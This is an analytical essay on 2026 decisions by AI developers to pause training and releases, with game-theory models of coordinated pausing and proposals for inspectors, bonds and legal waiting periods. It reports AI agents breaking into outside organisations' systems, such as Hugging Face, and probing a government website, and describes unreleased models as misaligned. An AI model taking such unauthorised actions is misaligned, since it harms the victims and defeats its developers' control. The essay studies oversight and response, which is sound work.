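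The leaders had plenty of time, so this was not a sudden shock. They had told prospective investors about a delay in October, and a spokesperson mentioned delayed pretraining to Axios six days before Amodei's essay appeared. The training also hadn't begun, so they didn't have to stop anything. The decision shows that Anthropic's leaders will give up some time for safety when nothing forces them to, but it reveals little about what they would do if they had to decide overnight about a model already on sale.

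The six-week delay may have been easier to afford than most, because Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. But it had disclosed the delay before the sale, when bad news could have lowered the price. Six weeks is also a sacrifice if the leading developers are as close together as Amodei believes.

### Telling the people affected

Developers were quicker to stop their own work than to warn organisations whose systems agents had already entered. Stopping work protects the next possible victim, but those organisations can't check their systems until someone tells them.

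| Event | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Claude breaches three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| OpenAI restarts its paused training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

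Google disclosed its breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test by an outside firm, and blamed a misconfiguration.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was also slow to notify Australia about the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Altman gave a partial explanation in September. He wrote that OpenAI was dealing with cases in order of severity and adding staff, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. He also let other companies decide whether to publicise weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.

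Both reasons justify some delay before telling the public. They are weaker reasons to delay a private warning, which only needs to give the time of the activity and the systems involved. Sorting cases by severity also takes longer when a developer has let many of them build up.

Some victims may not know which developer to ask. Agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. A government in that position depends on developers to search their own records and come forward.

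### Who argued for what?

The best evidence of division appeared late in the year. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to never release future frontier models outside the companies.

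These people disagreed partly about whether researchers could find a solution in time. They also suspected that their leaders had different aims from their own. Several employees feared that executives would put profit above safety, and some thought executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

Keeping models internal, an apparent compromise between releasing them and stopping, would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model did most of the damage. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

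Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their views are in companies this large. Employees who are content with their leaders also have less reason to talk to a reporter. The article shows that there is a debate, but it doesn't connect anyone's position to the decisions of July, August or September.

Some public statements suggest that leaders and safety staff agree about the danger. Altman told a newsletter in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, approvingly quoting an essay by his chief executive. Leaders and safety staff may still disagree about what to give up because of the danger.

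The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is about how the company organised its advice, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July to streamline the company before a share sale, and it has not withdrawn the report. In a correction to Constantin's article on the subject, the outlet quotes OpenAI's denial and admits that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing.

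If the Financial Times is right about the date, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic dangers about a week before the company had to assess Astra. OpenAI still reached a conclusion within days, so the reorganisation doesn't seem to have stopped it from acting. The change could have affected how well staff understood the results, but that is much harder to see from outside.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn is also contested, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested publicly. A dismissal can discourage other staff from raising an alarm, whatever the reason for it. But the dismissals do not prove that the three had opposed a particular decision and lost.

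Little is known about what happened higher up at OpenAI. Neither of its two August statements mentions its advisory group, the board's safety committee or Altman. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, the committee's chair, would not say in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. The committee may have pressed for the pauses of 2026, merely approved them or heard about them afterwards.

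No public account shows that factions blocked or delayed any of these stops. This doesn't establish that none did, because a company that had argued for a week before pausing would have little reason to disclose it.

### Can the companies' accounts be trusted?

Almost all the dates and reasons given for these decisions come from the companies that made them. Those companies had an interest in appearing careful, and when OpenAI warned about Astra, it also told potential customers how capable the model was.

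The more serious problem is that developers don't announce a decision to carry on. Suppose a developer receives 20 serious warnings, stops work after 8 of them and publicises every stop. An outsider sees 8 warnings and 8 stops, although the developer carried on after the other 12. The record of 2026 therefore shows what some responses looked like, but not how often developers respond to a warning.

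Outside sources support parts of the record. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. METR and Redwood published their own reports on the breach on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI has also admitted things that make it look bad, including the missed signals before July and the confusion of 20 September, and it had little to gain by inventing them.

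These checks cover models and computer systems far better than they cover management. In its August report, for instance, METR investigated how the agents behaved and worked together, but no outsider has published a comparable investigation of how executives decided to pause or restart. The companies' dates and descriptions of what they stopped are fairly credible, since investigators, victims or staff could contradict them, but their explanations of why they stopped are less credible.

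### Required, permitted or improvised

In the table below, an action is *required* if a published rule obliged the developer to take it, *permitted* if a rule gave someone the power to take it but didn't oblige them to, and *improvised* if no published rule clearly covered it. Developers also have unpublished procedures, so some improvised actions may have followed one of those.

| Action | Type | Reason | What had to happen before work resumed |
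|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses access to a long-running model | Improvised | Existing tests didn't measure the failures | New tests and closer oversight |
| OpenAI halts research runs after the Hugging Face breach | Permitted | Its incident plan let teams contain incidents | A separate safety check for each job |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August | Required, though perhaps not in full | A Critical model needs safeguards during development | Each job had to meet stricter security controls |
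| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Improvised | It probably began before the Astra finding | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run until 28 August | Improvised | No rule covered a run that hadn't begun | More evidence of alignment, with no stated amount |
| OpenAI stops one run on 20 September | Required if the 30-minute rule applied | The alert may have concerned a critical boundary | Nothing: OpenAI abandoned the model |
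| OpenAI pauses all its most capable models, September | Improvised | The rule covered only the activity that raised the alarm | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permitted | The leadership decides on releases | A better balance between ability and unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training | Improvised | Its policy no longer made a general promise to pause | No published test; the training pause lasted several weeks |
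| Anthropic delays pretraining | Improvised | No incident or threshold triggered it | Progress on security and safety that satisfies Anthropic |

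## Can one developer's rule hold while its rivals carry on?

Each stop in 2026 applied only to the company that made it. When OpenAI paused its training in September, its rivals could keep working, so anyone at OpenAI who opposed the pause could argue that the company would fall behind and that nobody would be safer, because somebody else would soon build an equally dangerous model.

Both claims mean that the chance of harm must be higher before stopping looks worthwhile. Suppose stopping costs a company $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the danger is real. A leader should stop if the chance of harm is above 5%. If a rival's model would cause three-quarters of that harm anyway, stopping prevents only $25 million, and the threshold rises to 20%. If customers also leave for the rival and double the cost of stopping, the threshold rises to 40%. A leader who puts the chance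 of harm at 10% would stop in the first case and carry on in the other two. So factions that agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to stop if they differ on what a competitor will do.

The argument about rivals is strongest in a capability shock, when several companies may be close to building the same thing. It is weak in a containment incident, because the harm comes from the developer's own run, and stopping that run prevents the harm whatever rivals do.

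### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both reached a dangerous capability, and each must pause or carry on. Each number is a rating of how good an outcome is for one company, counting profit and whatever danger its leaders care about.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A carries on | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

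If B pauses, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by pausing. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by pausing. A does better by carrying on either way, and so does B, so they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Axios applied the term to AI developers in July in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

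An unconditional promise to pause doesn't help A. If A will pause whatever happens, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by carrying on, so it carries on and A gets 0. The faction at A that opposed the promise can then point every week to the growing gap between A and B, which makes the promise harder to keep.

Suppose A promises to pause only for as long as B does, and inspectors inside both companies would immediately report a restart. If B carries on, A will too, so B gets 3 by pausing and 1 by carrying on. B therefore pauses, and A has the same reason to.

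Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every secret restart. If they catch one with probability *q*, cheating gives B an average of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 if *q* is above one-third. But if a secret lead were worth 13 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 83% of restarts. Leaders who expect AI to speed up its own development may well think a short lead is worth that much.

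Two factions in the same company may also disagree about the numbers. Someone frightened by the danger might value racing ahead alone at only 2. With the other numbers unchanged, that person would want to pause if the rival paused, and would risk pausing first if the chance of the rival following was above 50%. Reliable news of the rival's plans might be enough to persuade this person, but a colleague who values a lead at 4 would also need inspections or a penalty.

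Anthropic offered in June 2026 to slow down if its rivals did, but the offer included no inspectors to check compliance. The company cited arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made much the same complaint as Tech Trenches, calling the offer "cost-free" rhetoric in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. A company would better show its sincerity by helping to build the inspections that would let a rival accept such an offer.

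### Did investors punish a delay?

In the example, a company that pauses alone gets 0, but there is little evidence of how much such a company would actually lose. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's models, according to Scripps News. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a disadvantage. Neither gave a public figure for the loss.

Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay, which is a little evidence of how investors respond to such a decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a rise of roughly 7% at the opening, and The Straits Times reported that the shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading.

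This does not show that investors rewarded Anthropic for caution. The shares had traded for less than two weeks and had been volatile. They had fallen below their $83 listing price the week before and, judging by the figures, had already recovered to about $91.50 before the essay appeared. Anthropic's value had dropped from $2 trillion on its first day to about $1.3 trillion, during a wider fall in AI shares. Prospective investors had also known about a delay since October.

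Other news could have moved the price too. Nolan reports that there were unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, though some experts thought the rumours were overblown. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposal for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. A better test would compare Anthropic with other AI companies over several weeks, preferably after it had withdrawn a model that was earning money.

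### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way for developers to stop at the same time. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. It also restricts similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research.
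3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause. In the weakest, a developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the two-developer example, that pressure would have to lower a developer's payoff by more than 1 to outweigh the gain from carrying on. In the second version, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. The strongest version makes testing and pausing a legal duty.

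The shared auditor helps in a shock because it can notify every developer at once, and no company has to rely on a competitor's word. But Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are "similar". Suppose OpenAI reported a dangerous result on a Friday night. Leaders at Google who wanted to carry on could say their model worked differently, and they might still be arguing on Monday. The scheme would work faster if developers had to pause every model above a certain size until the auditor cleared it.

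Alaga and Schuett also pass on the advice that developers should plan other uses for the computers that a pause would leave idle, and avoid promising release dates. Both steps reduce what a developer loses by pausing, so they weaken the internal case against it even if no rival joins in.

In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts agreed only to a principle, and people could easily disagree during a crisis about whether a capability is "sufficiently" dangerous.

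### Exchanging plans

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam suggests that developers exchange plans before a crisis. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha argues that today's frameworks focus on preventing disasters. When prevention fails, leaders at different organisations will either discuss the response for the first time or act without knowing what the others are thinking.

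Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and could keep the plans themselves confidential.

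Two developers might each plan to withdraw a dangerous model and send essential customers, such as hospitals, to the other. Each plan works if only one company withdraws its model. If both do so on the same night, the hospitals have no replacement, a problem neither company could discover by reading only its own plan.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that organisations post a bond and lose it if they don't act when their declared trigger is met. In the two-developer example, a bond of 2 would cut the reward for carrying on from 4 to 2 if the rival pauses, and from 1 to −1 if it doesn't, so pausing would be the better choice either way. But a developer that posted a bond alone would pause alone and get 0, so both would have to post one at the same time. Someone would also have to stop them from choosing triggers so extreme that they are never met.

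Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When players didn't know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. The result supports agreeing on clear thresholds, though a game can't reproduce the pressures on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

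Companies may resist the registry because vague plans leave them more freedom. Escape clauses in existing safety frameworks already let a developer respond to its rivals' conduct, but only by lowering its safeguards. Mengesha's plans would also specify when the developer must do more.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for inspections first and limits later. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

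Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. In July, "Pacing the Frontier", a letter whose signatories included OpenAI researchers, had said that the world still lacked the tools to slow progress across the industry. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, Fortune (2026) reported.

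Evaluators reassure a rival only if the rival trusts them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties give a suspicious competitor an excuse to reject the evaluators' findings, though they don't show that either organisation would hide a breach. A regulator could remove that excuse by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

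In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five elements for a law. Four were described earlier: risk assessments, independent tests with a government power to block models, inside evaluators, and a 60-to-90-day wait. The fifth is safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

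A legal wait is easier to sustain than a voluntary one. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose its whole lead. If the law makes every company wait, the faction that wants to carry on can no longer argue that domestic rivals will get ahead by ignoring the rule. But if the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, a company in second place could use its own new model at once and catch up.

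Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which good practices spread without a law requiring them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This could well spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks of training.

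### The case against a common limit

In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay is a fair counterexample to the claim that no company will wait alone. A faulty product can drive customers away, so a company sometimes has its own reasons to hold one back. Those reasons are weaker if outsiders would suffer most of the harm, or if the company can use the model internally to get ahead.

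Google has kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan allows companies to go on training and releasing models, so Google's releases don't necessarily contradict his support. Anthropic also released new models that autumn. But someone at Anthropic who opposed its delay could cite Google's releases as a reason not to wait.

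**Antitrust law** may prevent companies from agreeing to pause. Competitors who jointly hold back products usually harm customers, and courts condemn some such agreements without weighing their benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might block even a verified pause. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A Lawfare article suggests that American regulators could promise to weigh the benefits of genuine safety research before condemning it, and that lawmakers could legally protect responsible cooperation.

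This problem needs solving before a shock, because a lawyer asked about a joint pause at short notice will probably advise against it. Alaga and Schuett think notifying rivals through a third party could avoid some of the difficulty. A government order to every developer would avoid more of it, since the companies would not need to agree with each other.

Critics also suspect that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it describes Anthropic's leaders as seeming sincere. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote. The American Conservative predicts that only large companies could afford to comply.

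The last objection is strongest against audits and reports, which cost a small company proportionately more. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would delay whichever company had just built the most advanced model. A rule can benefit a company and also protect the public, so Amodei's motives don't determine whether this rule is good.

**National security** is the hardest objection. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, while China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei himself says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases.

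In the earlier example of a new model that doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait added about 38 days to a 120-day project. By a rough calculation, delays of that length would use up a six-month lead after about five models if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Restricting China's access to advanced chips, which Amodei also wants, might make the lead last longer. If each new model speeds up research more than the one before, the lead could disappear sooner.

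Inspections made the promise between companies A and B work, but they are also much harder to arrange between countries. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London research institute Chatham House, China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. The two governments could use their new hotline for reporting AI incidents to send a warning, but neither could use it to check that the other had stopped.

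### When outside bodies can act quickly

Wilkinson and colleagues compared three international crises to find out what helps governments act when nobody is clearly in charge:

| Crisis | Who led the response | What helped or hindered them |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries | They already had powers and expertise, every major economy was suffering, and officials understood how the losses spread |
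| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Private companies and, in Britain, the new National Cyber Security Centre | People respected the centre's expertise and shared information informally, but no international body had jurisdiction |
| COVID-19 pandemic | National governments, each in its own way | The World Health Organization couldn't enforce its advice, and governments disputed the origin of the virus and who was to blame |

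The study concludes that responses can be rapid if people accept an authority as legitimate, but fragment or stall if people dispute it. Crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. The financial response had four advantages at once: shared harm, existing institutions, agreement on the facts and concentrated authority.

The WannaCry attack also shows that local leaders can act without a central decision. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked files at over a third of England's hospital and health trusts. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. They protected themselves without first settling who was in charge nationally, and an AI developer can likewise stop provisionally while governments are still arguing.

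Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and Wilkinson and colleagues chose them partly because the responses differed. They were also more interested in the reforms that followed than in the first hours. Speed also had a drawback, because poorer countries had little say in the financial rules that came out of the crisis.

In 2026 the American government acted without waiting for a new AI law, which fits the finding about existing procedures. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were concerned about similar capabilities. But Fortune described a policy with few rules and little transparency, so a developer couldn't easily know beforehand which test result would lead to an order to stop.

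Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving public AI safety institutes formal crisis powers with triggers set in advance. They also want governments to draft agreements before they need them. For example, other countries agreed in 2016 to an American plan to phase out certain greenhouse gases. American officials had prepared the plan years earlier, which made the final agreement quicker.

If an institute could order every leading American developer to withhold a particular kind of model for 72 hours, opponents of stopping within each company could no longer argue that domestic rivals would carry on. Leaders could use that time to find out whether the danger was real. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the officials who would hold such a power. A time limit would answer part of that objection, especially if officials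 needed a court's approval to extend the order.
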